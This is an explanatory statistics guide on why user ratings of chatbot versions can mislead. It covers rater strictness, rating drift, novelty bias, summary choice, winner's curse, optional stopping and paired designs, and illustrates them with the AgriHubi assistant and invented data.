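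For AgriHubi, the distribution of ratings is more informative than the mean. If the share of easy questions had risen from 40% to 61% and the answers had stayed the same, the share of 5s could have grown from 3% but would have stayed below 5%. In August, 21% of ratings were 5s, and the share of 4s had fallen from 25% to 9%. Even allowing for small samples, a change in the mix of easy and hard questions does not explain this pattern well. Either some answers had become much better, or the raters were using the scale differently.

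## How changes in raters, scale and system confuse a comparison

Besides a change in the question mix, the jump in AgriHubi's 5s could have come from different people giving the ratings, the same people judging by a different standard, or a change in the rating form. Readers can't distinguish these explanations from a table of ratings.

### Different people

A rating reflects the rater's strictness as well as the quality of the response. When a stricter rater joins, the average falls by the difference in strictness times that rater's share of the ratings, even if the system stays the same.

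Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches from March to August 2026, on nine aspects such as response delay and audio quality. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch, and a second joined on 21 May. Within the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's. By 10 August the second reviewer was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Adjusted for the reviewers, the agent's score had risen by 0.48 standard deviations since 9 May, but the unadjusted average had risen by only 0.13.

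One correction per reviewer would not be enough, because the difference between the two reviewers depended on the type of problem. The second was much stricter than the first about delays but hardly differed from her about frozen video. He reported critical failures in 2.0% of recordings, while she reported them in 5.0%. They mostly agreed on whether something had happened but disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and a rating from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) is entirely a matter of degree.

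Zhang and Esposito could make the adjustment because both reviewers scored some of the same batches. Those batches show how much the reviewers differ in strictness, and one reviewer's scores across several batches show how the agent changed. The method assumes that nobody steers the harder recordings to one reviewer and that each reviewer's strictness stays constant. The second assumption held only roughly, since the gap between the reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches. Comparing the reviewers also would not have revealed whether both had become stricter together, so Zhang and Esposito looked at support tickets, which do not depend on the reviewers. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is consistent with the agent improving.

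The AgriHubi team can't make this adjustment if its database doesn't record who gave each rating. With ten different users in each round and the intraclass correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, differences in how strictly users rate would typically move the gap between the rounds by about 0.3 of a point, as much as the whole observed gain. A clustered standard error allows for this only if both rounds drew their users from the same pool, and not if the pool changed, for example from advisers in April to farmers in August.

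### The same people, a different standard

People who get used to better AI systems may come to expect more of all of them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and can vote that both are bad. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17% over the period, rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that got many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

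The share rose by 1.9 points a month even when Chen and colleagues compared voters only with themselves, so a change in who voted does not explain the rise. The later newcomers arrived, the harsher they were on their first recorded vote, so they had probably formed their standards elsewhere. Practice also seems to matter, because within the same month, votes by people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers. Choices between the two answers were much more stable, and the stronger model of a pair won about the same share of the decisive votes at the end of 2024 as at the start.

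The log doesn't include the text of the questions, so harder questions could explain part of the rise, although controlling for language, subject and difficulty barely changed the size of the rise. The voter IDs come from network addresses, which several people can share. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or more slowly since.

If AgriHubi's raters had become stricter at the same pace, the share of poor ratings for an unchanged system would have risen by roughly 7 percentage points in four months. But the share of 1s and 2s fell by 8 points, so the true improvement would be larger than that fall. The comparison is rough, because rejecting two answers at once is not the same as giving one answer a 2.

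Fatigue can change a rater's standard within an afternoon. There is little evidence of how much it shifts ratings of chatbot answers, and recent studies mostly show how to guard against it. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant rated 620 answers without knowing which model had written them. They first practised on five questions with example answers that had already been rated, and then rated at most 60 answers per session. The researchers also randomised the order so that tiredness would affect all models equally. Randomising protects comparisons within a round, but not between a round with tired raters in April and one with fresh raters in August.

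### Knowing that the version is new

What people hear about a system before they try it also affects their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people complete three tasks with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first read a page that described the model accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker. People who read the stronger description expected the model to be more intelligent than those who read the weaker one did (5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79). The gap narrowed with use but remained. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the actual model.

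Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model itself, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. Participants rated the model as a whole after a single session, so it remains unclear how much a description changes ratings of individual responses. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and it agreed modestly with the human raters, who also agreed modestly with each other.

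Earlier research found similar effects. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people's expectations changed merely because researchers described a sham system as AI. Calling a system new may also be enough to change how people judge it. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, found that calling a mouse or keyboard new changed people's opinions and preferences more than their performance. People who were comfortable with technology showed the bias too. Results for mice and keyboards may not apply to chatbots, though, and direct evidence on new versions of an assistant is scarce.

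Testers may also want to please the developers, especially if they know the team has acted on their complaints. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports 450 interviews in Bangalore, in which people were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a product if they believed the interviewer had developed it. The preference persisted when the two products were identical, and even when the interviewer's was obviously worse. The factor rose to five when the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator.

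*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the researchers' hypothesis did not change the results. The two findings may be compatible, since knowing what a researcher expects is different from criticising a product in front of its apparent maker. A rating button probably puts less pressure on users than an interview does.

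Experts who run experiments on AI assistance say they often can't keep participants from knowing that they are using AI (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*). Paskov and colleagues add that researchers have to decide whether to treat participants' expectations as an error or as part of realistic use. A team comparing two versions of a chatbot has an easier task because it can hide which version wrote each response.

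Raters' rising standards lower the ratings in a second round, while novelty and politeness raise them, and these effects may not cancel out. To measure the net shift, a team can ask the second round's raters to judge some of the first round's responses without knowing which round they came from.

### A changed form

A score depends on the wording of the question, the labels on the scale and the other questions on the form. A 4 for "Are you satisfied?" and a 4 for "Is the answer correct?" are different measurements. Changing the form between rounds therefore changes what the team measures.

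In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) changed the tasks and the form in each of three rounds. The six researchers, at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat. One collected the answers and removed the chatbots' names, three evaluated the answers, and two analysed the evaluations.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
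| Prompts | 10 on real events, such as the Olympics | 7 on everyday problems, such as a refund for a late bus | 6 designed to mislead, such as one about a charter that does not exist |
| Form | 16 named criteria, each from 1 (never or none) to 5 (always or all) | 20 questions without criteria names, including satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | "Yes" or "no" to whether the answer had errors or gaps, with a description |
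| Answers per evaluator | 40 | 28 | 24 |

The first two forms look similar, but some of their scales run in opposite directions. Evaluators rated whether a response showed prejudice in the first round, where a good response got a 1, and whether it was free of prejudice in the second, where a good response got a 5. At least four of the 16 criteria changed direction like this. A flawless response that got 5s on the other twelve would have averaged 4.0 on the first form and 5.0 on the second.

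Oliveira and colleagues were mainly interested in how people judge answers. The evaluators rewarded long answers and long lists of references, often without checking them. One DeepSeek answer, about the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, had 48 missing sources and still received an average score close to 5. Evaluators mixed up criteria, for example lowering an answer's correctness score because it lacked detail. They also disagreed with each other, and the three gave the relevance of one answer about a train journey the lowest, the middle and the highest score. In the third round, Gemini correctly stated that a UNESCO charter did not exist and then listed changes related to it, and no evaluator reported the contradiction.

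These rounds do not show whether the chatbots got better or worse. The team deliberately made the prompts more misleading over time, the forms do not share a scale, and the companies may have updated their models during the months of testing. The team also lost its citation scores for the first round through a copying mistake. Oliveira and colleagues varied the tasks to provoke different kinds of error, not to measure progress, and the design suits that purpose.

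They do report that the evaluators drifted towards accepting plausible speculation, but this finding has the same problem. Evaluators and analysts described an overwhelming mental load, so fatigue may have contributed. The evaluators may also have missed errors because false premises are hard to spot, or because they checked less carefully when filling in a yes-or-no form. Without some prompts and questions common to all rounds, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

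AgriHubi's raters used a five-point scale in both rounds, but the August interface was entirely in Finnish, and a translated label can change what people take a 3 to mean.

### Which change raised the ratings?

Between rounds, the AgriHubi team changed the model, the document search, the length limit and the interface, so it would not know which changes had helped even if the raters and the form had stayed the same. Hasan and colleagues nevertheless credit the search and document preparation more than the larger models.

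Their argument assumes, to begin with, that the answers improved. Users' comments suggest so, but the interval for the gain in ratings includes zero.

It also assumes that the work on retrieval caused a good part of the improvement. This is plausible, since the answers became more complete once the team fixed the scanning errors and other faults in the processed documents. Developers can see such faults by reading the passages the system retrieves. Hasan and colleagues also credit the eighth iteration with a clear jump in scores. But they report no user ratings for the versions between the two evaluations, so the jump could have come from any change after April.

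The weakest premise is that larger models helped less, since Hasan and colleagues themselves describe PORO-2-70B as the most accurate model. In support of the premise, answers in Finnish became more stable when the team moved from PORO-34B to the much smaller PORO-2-8B. However, the team also improved the preprocessing in that iteration, and the smaller model belongs to a later series.

Finally, the argument leaves out the other changes. The higher length limit may have fixed answers that used to be cut off, or the longer answers may have impressed raters, as they did the evaluators in Aveiro. PORO-2-70B also responded more slowly, and testers often trusted slow responses less. A larger model could therefore give better answers without earning better ratings, which may partly explain why the paper's statements about model size seem to conflict.

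To test the claim, the team would need ratings for combinations of old and new parts, with the same length limit and interface throughout. Suppose the mean ratings were:

| | April's search | August's search |
|---|---|---|
| PORO-34B | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| PORO-2-70B | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The new search adds 0.2 with the old model and 0.4 with the new one. The new model adds 0.1 with the old search and 0.3 with the new one. Each change's effect depends on the other, so the search doesn't account for a fixed share of the total gain of 0.5. But the search adds 0.1 more than the model whether each is changed first or second. That 0.1 is the difference between the old model with the new search (2.8) and the new model with the old search (2.7). The search therefore matters more than the model exactly when the first of these versions scores higher.

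The team would need to run both mixed versions in the same weeks and assign users or questions to them at random. Testing them one after the other would bring back the problems with raters and seasons. Zhang and Esposito also found that their agent's adjusted scores changed noticeably in the periods between its three logged updates, so a difference between two periods need not come from the update that separates them. Paskov and colleagues report one expert's suggestion that a company releasing a feature in stages anyway can compare users who already have it with users who don't, provided that who gets it first is unrelated to their skill or motivation.

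If ratings vary as much as AgriHubi's did, such a test would need about 2,600 ratings of each mixed version to detect the example's difference of 0.1 between them.

The team can decide whether to keep the August version without this information, because users get all the changes together. But it needs the information to judge whether PORO-2-70B is worth its slower responses and extra hardware. Some August answers came from PORO-2-8B, and the database records which model produced each answer, so Hasan and colleagues could already publish the ratings for each model. These ratings would give only a first indication, because the paper doesn't explain when the system used the smaller model. If it mainly did so when the servers were busy, the comparison would mix the effect of the model with that of a slow system.

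## How the choice of measure or version can create an improvement

Even if AgriHubi's two rounds had used the same raters, the same form and the same kinds of questions, the team would still have had to choose how to summarise the ratings. Different summaries of the 114 ratings lead to different conclusions about whether the assistant improved. A team that tries several versions makes a similar choice when it decides which version's score to report.

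### Several summaries of the same ratings

A five-point scale is ordinal, meaning that it puts responses in order but its steps may not be equal. For example, users may readily go from a 3 to a 4 but keep the 5 for something exceptional (Syiem and Velloso, 2026, *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*).

Averaging ratings treats all steps on the rating scale as equal. Suppose one version gets ten 4s and another gets five 3s and five 5s, so both average 4.0. The second version is probably better if users reserve the 5 for outstanding answers, but the first is probably better if a 3 means that the farmer had to look the answer up elsewhere.

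Other common summaries avoid this assumption. A team can report the share of 5s, or of 4s and 5s together, and only has to decide where to cut the scale. This loses information, since the share of 4s and 5s stays the same when every 1 becomes a 3. A rank comparison uses the full order of the ratings. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen rating from one round is higher than a randomly chosen rating from the other, counting a tie as half.

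Applied to AgriHubi, and assuming that the ratings are independent, the summaries look like this:

| Summary | April | August | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.63 | 2.94 | 0.22 |
| Share of 5s | 3% | 21% | 0.003 |
| Share of 4s and 5s | 28% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Share of 1s and 2s | 46% | 38% | 0.45 |
| Random August rating beats random April rating | | 56% | 0.29 |

The p-values for the shares come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Ten of the twelve 5s were in August. A split at least this unlikely would occur about 3 times in 1,000 if chance alone had distributed the twelve 5s over the 114 ratings.

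The rank comparison pairs each of the 67 April ratings with each of the 47 August ratings, which makes 3,149 pairs. The August rating is higher in 1,442 of them, lower in 1,085 and equal in 622. Counting ties as half gives 56%. By the Mann–Whitney test, the standard test for this comparison, a result this far from 50% would not be unusual by chance.

So a team could truthfully report either that the share of excellent answers rose sevenfold or that the share of good answers hardly changed. Hasan and colleagues stressed the rise in 5s and the fall in 1s and 2s.

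The summaries are consistent once the gain is split by score. The share of ratings of 2 or more rose by 3 percentage points, of 3 or more by 8, of 4 or more by 1, and of 5 by 18. The mean of a five-point scale is 1 plus these four shares, so the four rises add up to the gain of 0.31, allowing for rounding, and about three-fifths of it comes from the 5s. It looks as if one rating in six moved from 4 to 5 while the others changed little. The ratings therefore support a change in the distribution, with more top scores, but no clear rise overall.

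Even the evidence from the 5s depends on how many people gave them, because three enthusiastic users could have given all ten of August's. If ten users had rated in each round, with the intraclass correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the p-value for the share of 5s would be roughly 0.05 instead of 0.003.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend comparing whole distributions before comparing any summary. In their invented example, Marines report less sadness than students on average, yet more Marines than students say that they are always sad, so a single average misdescribes both groups. They look for stochastic dominance, where one group has at least as large a share of ratings above every cut of the scale. August's ratings have this property in the sample, so spacing the steps differently could change the size of the observed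 gain but not reverse it. The gain would be 0.49 (p about 0.10) if the step from 4 to 5 counted double, and 0.22 if it counted half. However, August's lead at the cut between 3 and 4 is only one point, and another sample could easily reverse it.

### Does it matter if a team averages ratings anyway?

Researchers often analyse ordinal ratings as if the steps between them were equal. Syiem and Velloso examined a random sample of papers from CHI 2024 and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps. Of these, 154 were "non-parametric" tests, which many researchers choose in order to avoid that assumption. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals and found the same practice in every article that analysed ordinal data.

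*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* tries to separate two objections to averaging ratings. The measurement objection is that an average may not mean anything if the steps on the rating scale are unequal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) makes this objection, arguing that nobody can verify that a rater perceives the steps as equal and that averaging can even reverse the true preference between two systems. The statistical objection is that the usual tests give false alarms or miss real differences.

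Comparing mean ratings can show a difference in average quality that does not exist. In their examples, Liddell and Kruschke assume that a user has a continuous impression of quality and gives a rating from 1 to 5 depending on which cutpoints the impression falls between. The mean rating then depends on how much impressions vary as well as on their average. Suppose the cutpoints are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the impressions of two versions both average 4.0. If the impressions have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first version and 2 for the second, the mean ratings will be 4.0 and about 3.7. The second is lower because the scale cuts off the best impressions at 5 and leaves more room for the bad ones. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* also shows cases in which a real difference disappears or changes direction.

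The proposed remedy is an ordinal regression model, which estimates the cutpoints between ratings from the data, along with the difference between versions. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted such models to six sets of human ratings of generated text and used the results to simulate new studies. The ordinal model detected a true difference more often than the usual model in every setting, and it had about as much power with 50 texts as the usual model had with 100.

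The apparent gain, equivalent to doubling the sample, may partly reflect that the simulated ratings came from the same kind of model that performed best. *Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data* acknowledges this limitation in its own simulations of 10 and 30 ratings per group, where the ordinal model was also the most powerful. Less predictably, the t test, which compares means, was more powerful than the rank test.

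de Winter and Dodou (2010) defend the t test in *Five-Point Likert Items*. They defined 14 patterns of ratings, drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each combination of patterns, and compared the t test with the rank test. Both tests gave false alarms close to the intended 5% of the time, and their power was similar for most combinations. Derrick and White, in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, also found that the t test behaved well, and they consider it appropriate if the categories are equally spaced.

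These results don't refute Liddell and Kruschke. De Winter and Dodou counted false alarms only for two samples from the same distribution, while the problem Liddell and Kruschke describe arises when two versions have equal average quality but different spread. In one of the exceptions De Winter and Dodou found, one group's ratings were mostly 3s and 4s, while the other's included 40% 5s and 15% 1s. With 200 ratings per group, the t test missed the difference in 71% of samples because the means were close, and the rank test missed it in 9%.

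For AgriHubi, averaging probably does little harm, because both means are near the middle of the scale, where a wider spread is cut off about equally at both ends. A simple ordinal model would not describe the ratings well, because it assumes that a better version lowers all four cutpoints by the same amount. From April to August, the estimated cutpoints fell by 0.11, 0.20, 0.04 and 1.09 standard deviations. The last drop, for the cutpoint between 4 and 5, is so much larger than the others that one number cannot summarise the change. For most small studies, a mean with the full table of ratings beside it is enough, as long as the team draws its conclusion from both.

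### The best of several versions

Choosing among versions can create an improvement in much the same way as choosing among measures. Suppose a team tries eight equally good prompts, collects 50 ratings of each and keeps the one with the highest mean. The means differ only because of sampling error, so the team keeps the prompt whose error happened to be most favorable. Any one mean has a 16% chance of being more than one standard error too high, but the chance that at least one of the eight is that high is 75%.

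For K equally good versions with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest mean exceeds the true value on average by this many standard errors:

expected excess = K × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ is the normal curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. The formula takes each possible error x, the probability that one version has it and the probability that the other K − 1 versions all have smaller errors. With a standard deviation of 1.3, between April's and August's, the standard error for 50 ratings is 0.18, which gives:

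| Versions tried | Excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, with 50 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.32 |

A team that tries eight prompts that change nothing and picks the best will see an average "gain" of 0.26, almost as large as AgriHubi's. If the team tests each prompt against the old version, the best of the eight will look significantly better about one time in eight, compared with one in forty for a single new prompt.

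AgriHubi's own score probably escaped this, since the paper gives no sign that the team picked August's version for its score.

When the versions differ in true quality, the winner's score is overstated by less. Hu and Tang (2026) give a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a study of systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. The average overstatement is the figure from the table's middle column times e² / √(s² + e²), where e is the standard error of a score, s is the standard deviation of true quality among the versions, and the errors are independent. With eight versions, e = 0.18 and s = 0.3, the winner's score is 0.14 too high on average. The winner is also truly better than the average version by about 0.36, so picking it is sensible even though its score is unreliable.

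A score can overstate accuracy by far more when a system makes many choices with the same small test. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the score that guided the choices was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. On one task with a 16-question test, the reported gain from GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2.

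Large public tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, which ranks 173 models on 500 programming tasks. They estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

Readers can't always see how many versions were tested. On Chatbot Arena, companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), this let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, and that how much this inflates the published score depends on how alike the variants are. If the errors of eight versions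 had a correlation of 0.5, for example because the same people rated all of them, the excess of 0.26 would shrink to about 0.19.

The simplest fix is to collect new ratings of the winning version. The team chose it partly for its lucky ratings, so its first score is too high. The new ratings weren't used to choose it, so their errors are as likely to be negative as positive. The team should not pool them with the old ones, since an average of 50 old and 50 new ratings would keep half of the excess. It should also collect new ratings of the old version in the same weeks, for the reasons given in the last section.

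In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement of the gain. It also cut the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that was still as large as a typical gain.

The winner's score will usually fall in the fresh round. A team that responds by switching to the runner-up is selecting by luck again.

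### Stopping at a good moment

Ratings arrive one at a time, and developers naturally watch the average. If they stop as soon as the new version is significantly ahead, but carry on when it isn't, they get many chances to catch a lucky moment and only one to finish without one. The table shows how often two equally good versions produce a significant difference at some point, if the team tests at equal intervals and uses the 0.05 threshold each time:

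| Times the team tests | Chance of a false "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

As the number of tests grows without limit, the chance of getting a significant result approaches 100%, because the ratio of the difference to its standard error keeps drifting up and down as ratings come in and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

Stopping early also exaggerates the gain, because significant results from small samples generally overstate the difference. With ten ratings of each version and the standard deviation of 1.3 used above, a difference has to be at least 1.1 points to be significant.

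A developer can check the ratings every day for crashes and offensive answers and keep the 5% error rate, as long as they still collect the planned number of ratings. Ending the study early because one version does badly can also be right, provided that the team doesn't report the numbers as if it had planned that sample size.

### Remedies, from cheap to expensive

The team can easily choose one main measure before the round, and should base it on the decision it has to make. If a wrong answer about a pesticide could harm someone, the share of 1s and 2s matters more than the share of 5s. If the assistant has to win users over from a search engine that already works, the share of 5s may matter most. The team should also write down the number of ratings, which versions it will compare and which ratings it will leave out. Researchers call this preregistration when they file the plan publicly,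 but for an internal study, a dated note that colleagues can see provides most of the same benefit.

A team with a plan can still run further analyses, but the plan separates the result the team set out to test from those it came across. Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run and listed their deviations from it. In their exploratory runs, which had three repetitions, performance on one task ended up worse than it began. That loss did not reappear in the preregistered runs, which had eight. They later added four repetitions to another experiment after seeing its results, and labelled the combined p-values exploratory because the decision to extend had depended on the data.

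A team testing several measures or versions can correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. For the five summaries of AgriHubi, the rise in 5s passes because its p-value of 0.003 is below 0.05/5, or 0.01. The next smallest p-value, 0.22 for the mean, fails. The rise in 5s would survive a Bonferroni correction for up to 14 measures, so selection among summaries is unlikely to explain it. Changes in the raters or in how they used the scale could still explain it.

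Correcting for multiple comparisons requires no extra ratings but makes real gains harder to detect. With 50 ratings per version and a standard deviation of 1.3, a single comparison has a minimum detectable difference of 0.73. Testing eight new versions against an old one with a Bonferroni correction raises that to 0.93. Dividing the 400 ratings used for the eight new versions between just two versions, with 200 each, would lower it to 0.36.

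The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap, for instance because every version answers the same questions. Eight models combined with five prompts make 40 versions, which gives 780 pairs to compare. Arawjo recommends methods that take the overlap into account, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure for tests with at least 30 items.

Requiring a statistically significant gain helps prevent false claims of improvement, but it can be a poor rule for deciding which version to keep. Hu and Tang tried accepting each rewrite only if its gain was significant. On a question-classification task, the final results for two models were 7 and 12 points worse than when they kept whichever version scored higher, because the test also rejected real improvements. A team that must ship one of two equally expensive versions can reasonably ship the higher-scoring one without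 claiming that it is better.

Sequential tests let a team look at the results repeatedly and stop early without raising the false-positive rate, but in the worst case they need more ratings than a single test. For five planned looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method requires a p-value below 0.016 at each look instead of 0.05. To keep 80% power, the team must be prepared to collect about 23% more ratings. The O'Brien–Fleming method, from 1979, makes early stopping very hard but leaves the last threshold at about 0.04, so it needs only about 3% more. It is usually the better choice for a study with a few dozen ratings, where stopping early would save few of them anyway.

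Both methods need a fixed schedule of looks at the data, but anytime-valid tests do not. Hu and Tang describe one that works like a bet. Suppose users see two responses to each question and choose the better one. The team starts with one imaginary euro and always stakes half of what it has on the new version at even odds, so a win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the versions are equally good, each choice is a coin toss, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. The team may therefore check after every answer and declare the new version better once it has 20 euros. That takes, for example, eight wins in a row, or eleven wins and two losses. An ordinary one-sided test planned for five choices would need only five wins out of five.

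The 1 in 20 guarantee holds for one version chosen in advance and tested on new questions. It no longer applies if the team picks the best of eight versions and then places its bets on the same ratings it used to pick that version.

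## Comparing versions on the same questions

A different mix of questions, stricter raters or a new rating form can change a score between rounds, and a team can only partly correct for these differences afterwards. The team can avoid most of these problems by giving both versions the same questions and having the same people rate the responses in the same week.

In a paired comparison, two versions answer the same questions and the team analyses the difference between their scores on each question. In Wang's example, one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, which may simply have been easier. The same gap would mean more if both models had taken the same exam.

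### Why the difference becomes more precise

A hard question lowers the ratings of both versions, and so does a strict rater. When the team subtracts one rating from the other, whatever the two have in common drops out. The more the two versions' ratings rise and fall together, the less the differences vary. Miller gives the formula:

standard error of a paired difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

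SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two means, and r is the correlation between the two versions' ratings. r is 1 if the ratings have a perfect, increasing straight-line relationship, and 0 if one rating doesn't help predict the other. When r = 0, the formula is the same as for two independent rounds.

Suppose each version answers 47 questions, and each version's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3. Each mean then has a standard error of 1.3 / √47 = 0.19. If the versions had separate questions and raters, the difference between their means would have a standard error of 0.27. If they answer the same questions and their ratings have a correlation of 0.5, that standard error is 0.19, and the minimum detectable difference falls from 0.75 to 0.53. Without pairing, the team would need 94 ratings of each version to detect a difference of 0.53.

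When both standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r:

| Correlation between the versions' ratings | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

(Miller works through a case with a correlation of 0.5 and gives a saving of one-third, but his formula yields one-half.)

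A correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores is realistic for automatically graded tests. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, half of what two independent scores would give. The exception was multiple-choice tests on which models scored near chance, because lucky guesses don't coincide.

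Human ratings may correlate less. In the earlier example, users accounted for 30% of the variance, questions and their responses for 20%, and everything else for 50%. The correlation would be at most 0.5 if the same person rates both responses, and at most 0.2 if different people do. Randomness in the model's answers also limits it, since even one version answering the same question twice would not get identical ratings. Miller recommends publishing the correlation with the difference between versions, which also helps the next team plan its study.

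### A design for a small team

Suppose a team has an old version, a new version and eight people willing to spend half an hour each. It should draw questions at random from its log of user questions, after removing personal details and questions that make no sense outside their conversation.

If a team replayed only the questions that got bad responses, the ratings would rise even if the system had not changed, because part of a low rating is bad luck. This effect is called regression to the mean. The 31 AgriHubi responses that users rated 1 or 2 in April had a mean of 1.5. If two attempts by the same version at the same question correlate at 0.5, the April version would have averaged about 2.1 on a second attempt at those questions. A team that wants to study its worst questions has to run the old version on them again too, for comparison.

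The team then runs both versions on every question within a few days and records the exact state of each version. Small changes in the surrounding software can matter as much as the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that rerun the code of scientific papers. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI, the program that let it work on a computer, than with a later one.

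Blinding is meant to keep raters' expectations of a new version from influencing their ratings. Someone who is not a rater prepares the sheets, removes the version names, gives both responses the same layout and keeps the key. Blinding is rarely perfect. For example, AgriHubi's higher length limit in August would have helped many raters recognise the newer responses. At the end, the team can ask raters to guess which version was new, then report how often they were right.

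Showing finished responses also hides how long each version took, so the comparison leaves out a drawback if the new version is slower.

For each question, the team tosses a coin to decide which version's response the rater sees first. People judge the second response partly against the first, and they get tired, so a fixed order would consistently favor one version. The team also shuffles the order of the questions for each rater.

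Finally, the same person rates both responses to a question, ideally the person who asked it. With 40 questions, each of the eight people takes five and gives ten ratings. If they rate the first response before seeing the second, the first ratings also provide a small comparison of the versions that is unaffected by contrast between the two responses.

### Forty questions with yes-or-no scores

The following data are invented. Each of the 40 questions appears once, in the row for the old version's rating and the column for the new version's rating.

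| Old version's rating | New: 1 | New: 2 | New: 3 | New: 4 | New: 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

Suppose the team counts a rating of 4 or 5 as good. The old version gave 14 good responses (35%) and the new one gave 22 (55%). Both versions gave good responses to 11 questions and neither did on 15, so these 26 questions do not help decide which version is better. On the other 14 questions, the new version gave the only good response 11 times and the old version 3 times.

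McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 if the two versions are equally good. In that case, each of the 14 questions is like a fair coin toss, and the chance of 3 or fewer heads is (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 16,384 = 2.9%. Doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives the exact p-value, 0.057.

The exact test is too cautious for small samples. With 14 tosses, only a few p-values are possible, so the test's false positive rate stays below the 5% allowed. The mid-p version corrects this by counting only half the probability of the observed result in each direction. The chance of exactly 3 heads is 2.2%, so the mid-p value is 0.057 − 0.022 = 0.035.

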